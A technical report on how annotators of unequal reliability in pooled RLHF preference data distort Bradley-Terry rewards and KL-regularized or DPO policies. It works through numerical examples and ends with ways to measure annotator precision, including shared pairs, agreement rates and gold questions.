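# Annotators of unequal reliability in pooled preference data: effects on learned rewards and KL-regularized optimization

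## How comparisons become a reward and then a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model using people's judgments of its answers. Annotators, who may be people or, increasingly, other language models, read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers fit a *reward model* to these comparisons, which gives any response a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Large datasets draw on many annotators, who differ in care and knowledge, and some prompts are harder to judge than others. The usual method nonetheless treats every comparison as equally noisy. When this does harm depends on how the noise in the labels affects the reward, and how the reward then affects the trained model.

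### From comparisons to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments on the answers of many language models. An annotator compared two models' answers to a prompt asking who the president of South Africa is. One answer was "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred the other, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. Training uses the prompt, the two responses and the choice, with no measure of how much better the chosen response was.

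The standard way to get from such choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a *utility*, u(x,y), a quality that all annotators perceive with some noise. For two responses a and b to the same prompt,

P(a preferred to b) = σ((u_a − u_b)/τ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The number τ is the *noise temperature*. As τ approaches zero the annotator always picks the response with the higher utility, and as τ grows the choice approaches a coin toss. Many papers work with the inverse, γ = 1/τ, the *precision*; *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) uses the common name "rationality parameter" and observes that standard approaches hold it fixed for all feedback.

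*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains this formula with a model of how annotators choose. In each comparison, the annotator perceives each response's utility plus a random error and picks the response with the larger sum. The errors are drawn from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with scale τ. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution with the same scale, which gives the choice probability above.

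*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) offers a useful way to understand the temperature τ. Doubling τ has the same effect as halving every difference in quality, so it takes the square root of the odds of a correct label. If annotators label a pair correctly 90% of the time at τ = 1 (odds of 9 to 1), they label it correctly only 75% of the time at τ = 2 (odds of 3 to 1). The same rule gives the other entries below.

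| Correct at τ = 1 | At τ = 0.5 | At τ = 2 | At τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 55% | 53% |
| 75% | 90% | 63% | 57% |
| 90% | 99% | 75% | 63% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 91% | 76% |

This kind of noise mostly affects close calls, and at any value of τ the annotator still picks the better response at least half the time. It therefore describes an annotator who judges quality imprecisely better than one who clicks without reading, or one who misunderstands the instructions and marks the worse response. Those two cases need the *honesty parameter* η, the probability that an annotator reports the shared preference rather than its opposite. This report uses *reliability* as the general term for both τ and η.

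### The fitted reward already contains the noise

In practice, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it on the comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual loss for one comparison as −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are the model's scores for the preferred and the rejected response. This loss has no τ, which amounts to setting τ to 1 in the Bradley-Terry model, whatever the real noise was.

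The omission costs nothing in fit, because the data could not have supplied τ anyway. Multiply every utility by 3 and τ by 3 as well, and every choice probability stays the same. Add the same constant to the utilities of all responses to a prompt, and again nothing changes, since only differences within a prompt enter the formula. Comparisons therefore determine u/τ up to a shift for each prompt, and they determine nothing more. With enough data and a flexible enough reward model, the *learned reward* is

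r(x,y) = u(x,y)/τ + c(x),

where c(x) is an arbitrary constant for each prompt.

A learned reward is therefore measured in units of annotator noise. A gap of 1 between two scores means that annotators prefer the higher-scoring response with odds of about 2.7 to 1, or 73% of the time. The pair with 90% agreement has a gap of 2.2. If the same annotators had judged the same pair at τ = 2, the gap would have been 1.1. More labels would not remove this difference, because the smaller gap minimizes the loss even in the limit of infinite data.

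Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that in sequential decision tasks, noisy comparisons of this logistic kind can reveal more about a reward than noiseless ones. Because annotators err more often on close pairs, their error rate shows how close two options are, while error-free comparisons show only which is better. This inference requires that the analyst know the temperature and that the errors follow the assumed curve. Skalse and colleagues stress this dependence on the exact form of the noise. It is a demanding condition for data from real annotators.

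The ratio of utility to noise also appears in performance bounds. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how much true reward a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons. In its guarantee for noisy labels, the noise scale matters only relative to the spread of true rewards across responses.

To estimate τ separately, an analyst has to fix the scale of utility some other way. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Missing Coefficients* with a small model of one user's tastes, where utility is a weighted sum of known quality scores. They require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, which fixes the scale and allows τ to be estimated. A neural reward model has no such natural constraint. Developers often center its scores on zero, which fixes their offset but not their scale. Dividing the scores by their standard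 deviation would also fix the scale, by convention, and would remove any τ common to all the data.

### From the reward to a policy

A *policy* is a language model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability, π(y|x). Preference training starts from a *reference policy*, π_ref, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. If developers simply maximized the learned reward, the policy would drift toward responses unlike those the reward model was fitted on, where its scores are least trustworthy. They therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the reference policy and maximize, averaged over prompts,

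E[r(x,y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's responses. The *KL coefficient* λ is the weight of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, call this policy π* and collect the terms of the objective under a single logarithm. For each prompt the objective then equals λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π ‖ π*). The first part does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, exactly when π equals π*. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows what it is aiming at.

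Now substitute the learned reward, r = u/τ + c(x). The constant c(x) multiplies every response to a prompt by the same factor and disappears into Z(x), which leaves

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(u(x,y)/(τλ)).

Utility is divided by the product τλ. Noise in the labels thus has the same effect on the final policy as a heavier penalty.

Suppose the reference policy gives a and b equal probability, their utility gap is 2.2, as in the earlier example, and λ = 0.5. The trained policy then favors a by 81 to 1 if the annotators have τ = 1, but by only 9 to 1 if they have τ = 2. Lowering λ to 0.25 in the second case restores the 81 to 1 ratio. These differences are large because of the exponential, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that under a weak penalty even a small gap in reward can move a great deal of probability.

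If all annotators share the same temperature τ, sweeping λ over all positive values produces the same family of policies whatever τ is. The temperature only changes which λ produces which policy, so developers can compensate for τ by retuning λ. If they choose λ by testing the resulting models, they don't need to know τ.

However, retuning does not recover the information lost to noise. Fisher information measures how precisely data determine a parameter, and Liu and colleagues give the formula for it in a comparison. If we add τ to that formula, the information that a label on a close pair carries about the utility gap is proportional to 1/τ². Annotators at τ = 2 must therefore label about four times as many such pairs as annotators at τ = 1 to reach the same precision.

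### The DPO coefficient, and the several meanings of β

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same kind of policy without a separate reward model. It runs the solution above backwards. Let λ now weigh the penalty against utility itself, so that the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(u(x,y)/λ). Solving for utility gives

u(x,y) = λ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + λ log Z(x).

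In the difference between two responses to the same prompt the Z(x) term cancels. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives

P(a preferred to b) = σ((λ/τ) Δ),

where Δ is log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) minus log(π(b|x)/π_ref(b|x)), that is, how much further training has raised a than b on a logarithmic scale. DPO adjusts the policy directly to make the observed choices likely under this formula. The single number in front of Δ is the *DPO coefficient*,

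β = λ/τ.

Rafailov and colleagues set the noise scale to 1, so in their paper β and the KL coefficient are the same thing. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, carries the noise scale through the derivation and obtains the ratio. The labels cannot separate its two parts: β = 0.1 may stand for λ = 0.1 with annotators at τ = 1, or for λ = 0.2 with annotators at τ = 2. (Kruzhilov's experiments also show that β changes the size of the training updates, a complication that belongs with the effects on the policy.)

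In one formula τ multiplies λ and in the other it divides λ, because λ weighs the penalty against the learned reward in the two-stage method and against utility in the derivation of DPO. Noise has already shrunk the learned reward, so the two-stage penalty per unit of utility is τλ. In DPO, the penalty per unit of utility is λ itself, and β equals λ/τ. A developer who wants a penalty of 0.2 per unit of utility, with annotators at τ = 2, should therefore set λ to 0.1 in the two-stage method or β to 0.1 in DPO.

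Readers need to check how each paper defines β, because different papers use it for quantities that have opposite effects.

| Work | Its β, in the terms used here | What a higher β means |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | λ, which equals the DPO coefficient when τ = 1 | Policy stays closer to the reference |
| Kruzhilov | λ/τ, the DPO coefficient | Heavier penalty or cleaner labels |
| Halpern and colleagues | 1/λ | Policy moves further from the reference |
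| Aouad and colleagues | τ | Noisier labels |
| Skalse and colleagues | γ | Cleaner labels |
| Liu and colleagues | The DPO coefficient, later γ | Depends on the passage |

The meaning of τ also varies between papers. Liu and colleagues use it for the KL coefficient, and Kruzhilov uses it for the tolerance at which training effectively stops.

### When one temperature is not enough

The argument that λ absorbs τ holds only if there is a single τ. *PEBS* (2026) describes the standard practice as combining many annotators' preferences in one likelihood and fitting one scalar reward. This is *pooling*, which uses the same reward and noise scale for every comparison, regardless of who made it.

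Suppose instead that each annotator k has their own temperature τ_k. Annotator k's labels alone would give the reward u/τ_k. Two annotators with τ = 1 and τ = 2 agree on the ranking of every pair, but their labels imply reward gaps that differ by a factor of two. No single r can match both, so the pooled reward is a compromise that depends on who labeled which pairs. Changing λ afterwards rescales all the gaps together, so it cannot undo a distortion that varies between pairs. A model with a separate τ_k for each annotator can do better, but it recovers only the ratios between temperatures. It also needs *overlap*, meaning that annotators judge the same pairs, or pairs linked through shared responses or features.

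Temperature may also vary by prompt. With τ(x) in place of τ, the learned reward is u(x,y)/τ(x) plus a constant, and the policy divides utility by τ(x)λ. This preserves the order of the responses to each prompt but makes the penalty heavier on prompts that annotators found hard. In the earlier example, a λ of 0.5 would give odds of 81 to 1 on an easy prompt and 9 to 1 on a hard one, for the same gap in utility. *SP^2DPO* (2026) makes a similar point about DPO, that using a single β for the whole dataset treats a critical safety violation and a minor preference of style as equally informative.

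The two kinds of variation can occur together, since the same person may judge code well and medical advice badly. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) replaces the constant scale with a linear function of observed covariates and estimates it jointly with the reward. However, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves, for a related model with Gaussian noise, that preferences alone no longer determine the joint scale of reward and noise once the noise can vary between responses. Variation by prompt raises a similar difficulty. Because annotators compare responses only within a prompt, a prompt whose responses differ little in quality can produce the same labels as one whose responses differ a lot but are hard to judge.

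### Noise and disagreement

All of these formulas assume that annotators share one utility, u, and differ only in how accurately they perceive it. But annotators can also want different things. Suppose that half of the labels on a pair favor a short answer and half favor a thorough one. The two answers may be equally good and the annotators may be guessing. Or half of the annotators may firmly prefer brevity and the other half detail, in which case each group has its own utility, u_k, and hardly any noise. Both cases produce the same label totals. Better instructions and more careful annotators might help if the problem is that annotators perceive quality inaccurately, but they would not remove a real difference in values.

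Halpern and colleagues observe that the usual methods treat conflicting preferences by default as noisy observations of a common truth. Liu and colleagues first ask whether, when annotators differ, a reward model should estimate an average utility, the utility of a subgroup, or a separate utility for each person. In one borderline case, an annotator cares half as much as others about every difference in quality, and so has utility u/2 where the others have u. In the Bradley-Terry model, this annotator is indistinguishable from one who has utility u and twice the temperature. No set of comparisons can tell the two apart, so calling such a person unreliable is an interpretation.

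From here on, the analysis assumes that annotators share the same utility and differ only in how reliably they report it. The tests for disagreement later check this assumption against the data.

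## What pooling does to the learned reward

The effect of pooling on the learned reward depends on which annotators judge which pairs. If developers assign annotators to comparisons at random, the learned reward usually puts responses in the right order but shrinks large gaps between them more than small ones. If some kinds of comparison go mainly to careful annotators and others mainly to careless ones, the order can also be wrong. In crowdsourcing research, *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) notes that the plain Bradley-Terry model performs badly when workers differ in reliability.

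### An average of logistic curves

Suppose that all annotators share the utility u, that annotator k has precision γ_k, and that each comparison goes to an annotator picked at random. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) builds the same random assignment into its model of preference data. Write Δ for the utility gap u_a − u_b. Annotator k prefers a with probability σ(γ_k Δ), so a label from an unknown annotator favors a with probability

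p̄(Δ) = Σ_k w_k σ(γ_k Δ),

where w_k is the share of comparisons that annotator k judges. This is an average of logistic curves, some steep and some shallow, and such an average is not itself a logistic curve. A single Bradley-Terry model needs the log-odds, log(p̄/(1 − p̄)), to grow in proportion to the gap. Here they grow more and more slowly.

When the utility gap Δ is small, the logistic curve is almost straight, with σ(γΔ) ≈ 1/2 + γΔ/4. Averaging over annotators then replaces γ with the mean precision γ̄, so the pooled log-odds are about γ̄Δ. When the gap is very large, nearly all errors come from the least reliable annotator, whose error rate is about e^(−γ_min Δ). If that annotator provides a share w_min of the labels, the pooled log-odds are about γ_min Δ + log(1/w_min), and each further unit of utility gap adds only γ_min to them.

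The table shows this for two annotators, with γ = 2 and γ = 0.5, who each judge half of the comparisons. Their mean precision is 1.25.

| Utility gap | Correct at γ = 2 | Correct at γ = 0.5 | Pooled | Pooled log-odds | Log-odds per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 51.2% | 53.1% | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 62.2% | 75.2% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 73.1% | 85.7% | 1.79 | 0.89 |
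| 4 | 99.97% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 100% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 5.70 | 0.57 |

How strong the compression is depends on how much the precisions vary. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, derive an approximation for annotators with different rewards that also works here:

p̄(Δ) ≈ σ(γ̄Δ) + ½ σ″(γ̄Δ) Var(γ) Δ².

The second derivative σ″ is negative for positive gaps, so variance in precision lowers the pooled probability. For a gap of 1 in the example, an annotator with the mean precision would be right 77.7% of the time. The correction lowers this to 75.0%, close to the exact pooled value of 75.2%.

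The same pooled labels could have come from one annotator whose errors follow a distribution with heavier tails than the logistic. In principle, an analyst could therefore undo the compression by estimating the shape of the noise along with the scores, without knowing who gave which label. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) compares a method of this kind with Bradley-Terry in simulations. The Bradley-Terry scores were more biased than the flexible method's when the noise was normal or a mixture of normals, but usually less biased when it was standard logistic. The flexible method assumes the same noise distribution for every comparison, so it depends on annotators being randomly assigned to comparisons.

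### One scale cannot fit every gap

Suppose the same two annotators judge responses A, B and C, which have utilities 2, 1 and 0. The pooled log-odds are 1.11 for A over B, 1.11 for B over C, and 1.79 for A over C. No single reward can match all three numbers, because the gap between A and C would have to equal the sum of the two smaller gaps, about 2.2.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* measures this kind of misfit with a *cycle sum*. Go around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, and add the pooled log-odds of each response over the next:

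1.11 + 1.11 − 1.79 = 0.43.

For any scalar reward, the cycle sum is zero because each score is added once and subtracted once. The cycle sum therefore measures how far the labels are from fitting a single reward, without the need to train one. The paper also proves that a weighted average of squared cycle sums gives a lower bound on the reward model's extra loss, as long as the reward is nowhere more confident than the pooled labels.

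The paper is mainly about annotators who want different things. Their pooled majorities can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Here the majority prefers the better response in every pair, yet the cycle sum is still not zero, so a nonzero sum does not prove that annotators want different things. The sum is also hard to measure on a single triple. Distinguishing 0.43 from zero at two standard errors would take roughly 400 labels on each of the three pairs, so in practice the measure is useful only as an average over many triples.

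If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit spaces neighboring responses 0.99 apart, although the mean precision is 1.25. The fit understates how often annotators prefer the better of two neighbors (73%, when the true figure is 75%) and overstates how often they prefer A to C (88%, when the true figure is 86%). Its loss is only 0.0016 (0.3%) above the lowest possible value of 0.511, so a developer who watches only the validation loss will not notice these errors.

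The fitted scale also depends on which responses the annotators happened to see. With the same two annotators and three equally spaced responses, it comes out as follows:

| Distance between neighboring responses | Fitted score per unit of utility |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.81 |

A dataset of near-ties therefore gives a reward on a different scale from a dataset of easy pairs, even if the same people labeled both. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-copies of a response to the candidate set can also shift Bradley-Terry rewards. Such near-copies are common in text sampled from a language model. In the example, adding a copy of C lowers the fitted gap between A and B from 0.99 to 0.93, even with no new comparisons of A and B. If all annotators had the same precision, the copy would have no effect.

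### Random clickers set a ceiling

An annotator who clicks without reading has γ = 0. The rule for large gaps still holds, and each further unit of utility eventually adds nothing at all. If a share ε of the labels is random, the better response wins with probability (1 − ε)p + ε/2, where p is its chance with the other annotators. This never exceeds 1 − ε/2, so the pooled log-odds never exceed

log((2 − ε)/ε).

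With 10% random labels, the better response wins at most 95% of the time, which limits the learned reward difference between two responses to 2.94. The limit is 4.60 with 2% random labels and 2.20 with 20%.

The ceiling hardly matters for close pairs. If the other annotators have γ = 1 and 10% of labels are random, a true gap of 1 appears as a learned gap of 0.89, but a gap of 4 appears as 2.65 and a gap of 8 as 2.94. Suppose a good answer is 4 units better than a mediocre one and 8 units better than a dangerous one. When each is compared with the good answer, the other two look almost equally bad. Comparing the mediocre and dangerous answers directly would reveal the difference between them, again as a gap of 2.65. The ceiling applies to each directly compared pair, but a chain of closer comparisons can separate two responses by more than 2.94, so here too the learned gap depends on which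 pairs annotators compare.

If the reward model's scores for two responses differ by 6, a label that agrees with their ranking adds 0.002 to the loss, and a label that disagrees adds 6.0. A few random labels on such pairs are therefore enough to pull the scores closer together.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) addressed this early on in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where contractors compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. In fitting the reward, they assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answered uniformly at random, reasoning that people make errors at a constant rate however large the difference in reward between the clips. This term, which the standard reward-model loss lacks, limits how probable the model can consider any answer, so the reward no longer has to shrink to explain an occasional absurd label. *Models of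 human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that Christiano and colleagues do not explain the choice of 10%, and tries a version that fits the rate to the data. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives each rater a separate probability of following the Bradley-Terry model rather than choosing at random.

### When the order survives

Even so, pooling with random assignment can leave the order of the responses intact. The reason is a theorem in *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023). When the reward model's input omits something that affects the labels, such as the annotator's identity, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. In this setting, a response's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another response. The theorem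 assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly, and a reward model free to give each response any score.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which means that for every response y

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of p̄(y preferred to z).

The fitted model may get individual pairs wrong, but it reproduces each response's average win rate. The left side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher score.

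If annotators share a utility and a is better than b, then every annotator with positive precision chooses a over any third response more often than they choose b over it, and chooses a over b more than half the time. Averaging over annotators cannot reverse this, so a has the higher Borda count and the higher score, whatever the mix of precisions. In the example with utilities 2, 1 and 0, the win rates are 80%, 50% and 20%. Random clickers move all win rates toward 50% but do not change their order, so a large enough dataset gives the right order even if most labels are random. Annotators who mark the worse response as better are a greater risk because they can reverse the order.

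The result carries over to DPO. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with enough data, DPO raises the probabilities of responses relative to the reference policy in the order of their Borda counts. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026) analyzes DPO itself as a voting rule.

If annotators don't compare all pairs equally often, the fitted reward can rank a worse option above a better one. Suppose D, E, F and G have utilities 2, 1.8, 0.9 and 0, and the two annotators from before, still assigned at random, judge only three of the pairs. Comparing D with G gives log-odds of 1.79. Comparing E with F and F with G, which both have a utility gap of 0.9, gives 1.02 each time. The fitted reward puts D 1.79 above G and E 2.03 above G, so E ranks above D, although D is better and every annotator would be more likely to choose D over E. This happens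 because compression shrinks the one large gap more than the two small ones. Real preference data are closer to this design than to one that compares every pair. Halpern and colleagues describe them as covering only a sparse set of pairs, with the reward model left to generalize to the rest.

Developers sometimes collect several labels on a pair and keep only the majority vote. According to Halpern and colleagues, Bradley-Terry fitting then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. With a shared utility, random assignment and enough labels, this gives the same order as before, but the reward gaps change again. In the two-annotator example, taking the majority vote of three random annotators raises the log-odds for a utility gap of 1 from 1.11 to 1.70. If some pairs get three votes and others only one, the resulting labels differ in reliability even if all annotators are equally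 reliable.

These results assume that annotators share a utility. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two types of annotator whose utilities differ. In it, raising everyone's noise temperature from 1 to 2 reverses the learned order of two responses, even with infinite data. A change in temperature cannot reverse the order when annotators share a utility and all pairs are compared equally often.

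### When the order fails

So far, every kind of pair has gone to the same mix of annotators. Now suppose that utility is 2 × accuracy + 1 × style, and that the reward model has to learn these two weights. Some prompts yield pairs of responses that differ only in accuracy, and these go to annotators with γ = 0.4. Other prompts yield pairs that differ only in style, and these go to annotators with γ = 1.5.

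| Responses differ by one unit of | Utility gap | Precision | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Style | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each fitted weight is the true weight times the precision of the annotators who judged that kind of pair. Accuracy has twice the weight of style in the true utility, but style has almost twice the weight of accuracy in the learned reward.

If one response to a new prompt is a unit more accurate and the other a unit more stylish, the accurate one is better by 1, but the learned reward scores it 0.7 lower. The learned reward therefore predicts that annotators will choose the accurate response only 33% of the time. Both groups would choose it more often than not, the less precise annotators 60% of the time and the more precise ones 82%. With these two kinds of pair, the trade-off reverses whenever the ratio of the precisions (here 3.75) exceeds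 the ratio of the true weights (here 2).

Routing easily produces this pattern. A developer may send short conversational prompts, where responses differ mostly in tone, to a small experienced team, and long technical prompts to a large pool of contractors who have little time to check facts. Neither group is biased, but label precision now varies with the feature that separates the responses. A reward model trained without annotator identities can't distinguish low precision from low importance, so it undervalues accuracy. If specialists instead judge all the technical prompts and a careless pool judges the rest, the reward will overvalue accuracy. Even without deliberate routing, the same person may judge the two kinds of pair with different precision, because style is visible at a glance while a factual error may take ten minutes to find.

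Random assignment would prevent most of the damage from routing. If half of the labels on each kind of pair came from annotators with γ = 0.4 and half from annotators with γ = 1.5, the fitted weights would be 1.52 for accuracy and 0.89 for style. Compression would lower their ratio from 2 to 1.7, but accuracy would still count for more than style.

Adding comparisons that force a trade-off between accuracy and style also helps. In each added pair, one response is a unit more accurate and the other a unit more stylish, and the pairs are split evenly between the two groups. If the original routing is otherwise unchanged, the two fitted weights are equal once these pairs make up about 13% of the data. When they make up a third, the weights are 1.34 and 0.92. This precaution takes little effort, but developers must first know which features are at risk.

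More data of the original kind does not help, because the fit approaches 0.8 and 1.5 as the number of labels grows. With 1,000 labels of each kind, the learned advantage of style over accuracy is about 6.6 standard errors from zero, and with 100,000 of each it is about 66. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) likewise report that confidence intervals shrank around biased scores in simulations of pooled judges.

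The error in the routed example can't be detected from the fit. Each kind of pair follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the two wrong weights reproduce every choice probability in the training data, the cycle sums are zero, and the loss is as low as it can be. The fit would be just as good on a held-out set with the same routing. With random assignment, by contrast, unequal precision leaves a nonzero cycle sum and slightly raises the loss. In the routed example, the error appears only when the model has to weigh accuracy against style, as it will in use.

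Sharing weights across responses can also cause reversals for another reason. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. In some populations with differing preferences, every annotator prefers one response to another but the fitted reward ranks them the other way around, even though the fit included everyone's judgment on every pair. This happens because the same weights are fitted to all the comparisons, and the many comparisons that favor other weights outweigh the unanimous one. Trade-off pairs therefore make a reversal less likely but don't rule it out.

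Unequal precision does not explain every annotator error. In *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine a coding expert and two general-purpose judges comparing a correct but terse answer with a polished one that contains a fatal bug. The expert prefers the correct answer 62% of the time, and each of the others prefers the polished one 85% of the time. In the pooled labels, the correct answer wins only 31% of the time, and collecting more labels only increases confidence in the wrong ranking. Giving each judge a separate precision would not fix this, because the generalists miss the bug consistently and so are no noisier than the expert.

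## Measuring how much annotators differ in reliability

If a developer discards the record of who labeled what, no later analysis can show how reliable each annotator was. The developer therefore has to plan for this measurement when collecting the comparisons. The steps, in order, are to keep annotator identifiers, have annotators judge some of the same pairs, include questions with known answers, show some comparisons to the same person more than once, and randomize who judges each pair and which response comes first.

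### Identifiers and shared pairs

Each label should include a persistent annotator identifier (a pseudonym is enough), the time, and the on-screen order of the two responses. For a language model acting as a judge, the identifier should cover the model version and the exact prompt, because a change in either can change the labels. These records are enough to show which annotators work implausibly fast or nearly always pick the first response. But if two annotators judged different pairs, differences between their labels may come from the pairs, so identifiers are of limited use unless annotators judge some of the same pairs.

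Datasets vary widely in how often annotators label the same samples. *HelpSteer2* (2024) used roughly 1,000 annotators, whose samples rarely overlapped. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, in which 2,582 prompts have at least 10 annotators each. The dataset's median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM.

If two annotators judge the same pair, the ratio of their precisions follows directly. On a pair with utility gap Δ, annotator k picks the better response with log-odds γ_k Δ. Nobody knows Δ, but it is the same for both annotators and cancels:

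γ₁/γ₂ = log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) / log(p₂/(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their chances of picking the better response. If one annotator picks it 88.1% of the time and the other 62.2%, the log-odds are 2.0 and 0.5, so the first is four times as precise.

Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) prove in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* that the log-odds on one pair give each annotator's precision, up to a scale that all annotators of that pair share. They tested the estimate on two simulated annotators with precisions of 0.01 and 1. In each of 100 simulations, a program took 1,000 random actions, some of which were queries to one of the two. After rescaling so that the larger estimate equaled 1, the mean squared error was 0.061. This amounts to a typical error of about 0.25, or 25 times the smaller precision, though Freedman and colleagues call the result accurate. The test shows that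 the method can tell a near-random annotator from a good one, but not that it could tell a precision of 0.5 from one of 0.7.

The formula also requires the probabilities p₁ and p₂ on a single pair, and one label gives very little information about them. Even with 100 independent labels from each annotator in the example, the 95% interval for the ratio of 4 would run from about 1.7 to 9.5. A language model can judge the same pair 100 times, but a person's repeated labels would not be independent because they would remember their earlier answers.

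For people, the developer has to combine many shared pairs, and applying the formula to average accuracies gives the wrong answer. Suppose half of the shared pairs have a gap of 0.5 and half have a gap of 3. Annotators with γ = 2 and γ = 0.5 would then be right 86% and 69% of the time, and the formula would give a precision ratio of 2.3 instead of the true 4. Estimating each pair's gap together with the precisions avoids this bias.

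### Why agreement rates mislead

Most projects instead report how often annotators agree. If two annotators pick the better response with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

1/2 + 2(p₁ − 1/2)(p₂ − 1/2).

An annotator's agreement rate depends on the other annotator's accuracy as well as their own. Someone who is right 90% of the time agrees 82% of the time with an equally accurate annotator, but only 58% of the time with one who is right 60% of the time.

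Agreement also depends on which pairs an annotator receives. Suppose an annotator with γ = 2 receives close pairs with a gap of 0.3, and one with γ = 1 receives easy pairs with a gap of 2. The first is right 65% of the time and the second 88%, although the first is twice as precise. If a developer sends hard prompts to specialists and then ranks everyone by agreement, the specialists may rank last. A fair comparison uses only pairs the annotators share, or random samples from the same pool.

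Annotators' agreement with the majority label is also misleading if the majority includes their own vote. If three annotators choose at random between two responses, each agrees with the majority 75% of the time. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an extreme case in HelpSteer3, a later dataset in the HelpSteer series, where annotators agreed 100% of the time with the non-tied labels they had helped to form. The paper therefore bases its conclusions on how often a withheld annotator agreed with the others. That agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher where the others' judgments were strong than where they were weak.

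Chance-corrected measures such as Cohen's kappa adjust for agreement expected by chance, not for the difficulty of the comparisons. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each label. When one label dominates, kappa can be near zero despite almost perfect agreement. In one check in *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed on 97.75% of judgments, but chance agreement was 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010. The annotators may have been careful, but the data contained too few exceptions to show it. In pairwise comparisons with random response order, both positions win about equally often, so chance agreement is about 50%, and an observed agreement of 80% gives a kappa of about 0.6.

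### Gold questions and how many to use

A gold question is a comparison whose right answer the developer already knows, so it can test an annotator without relying on other annotators' answers.

Suppose that an acceptable annotator gets 80% of gold questions right and an unacceptable one 70%. The developer is willing to flag 5% of acceptable annotators by mistake and wants to catch 80% of unacceptable ones. With p₀ = 0.8 and p₁ = 0.7, the number of questions needed is approximately

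n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% error rate and 80% power. The result is 109 questions, and the test flags anyone who scores below about 74%.

| Acceptable accuracy | Unacceptable accuracy | Gold questions per annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 29 |
| 90% | 80% | 69 |
| 80% | 70% | 109 |
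| 80% | 75% | 419 |

If gold questions make up 5% of the work, an annotator has to label 2,200 comparisons to answer 110 gold questions. To compare two annotators with each other rather than with a fixed standard, a developer needs about 230 gold questions for each, because both scores are uncertain. In a pool of 400 acceptable annotators, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 20.

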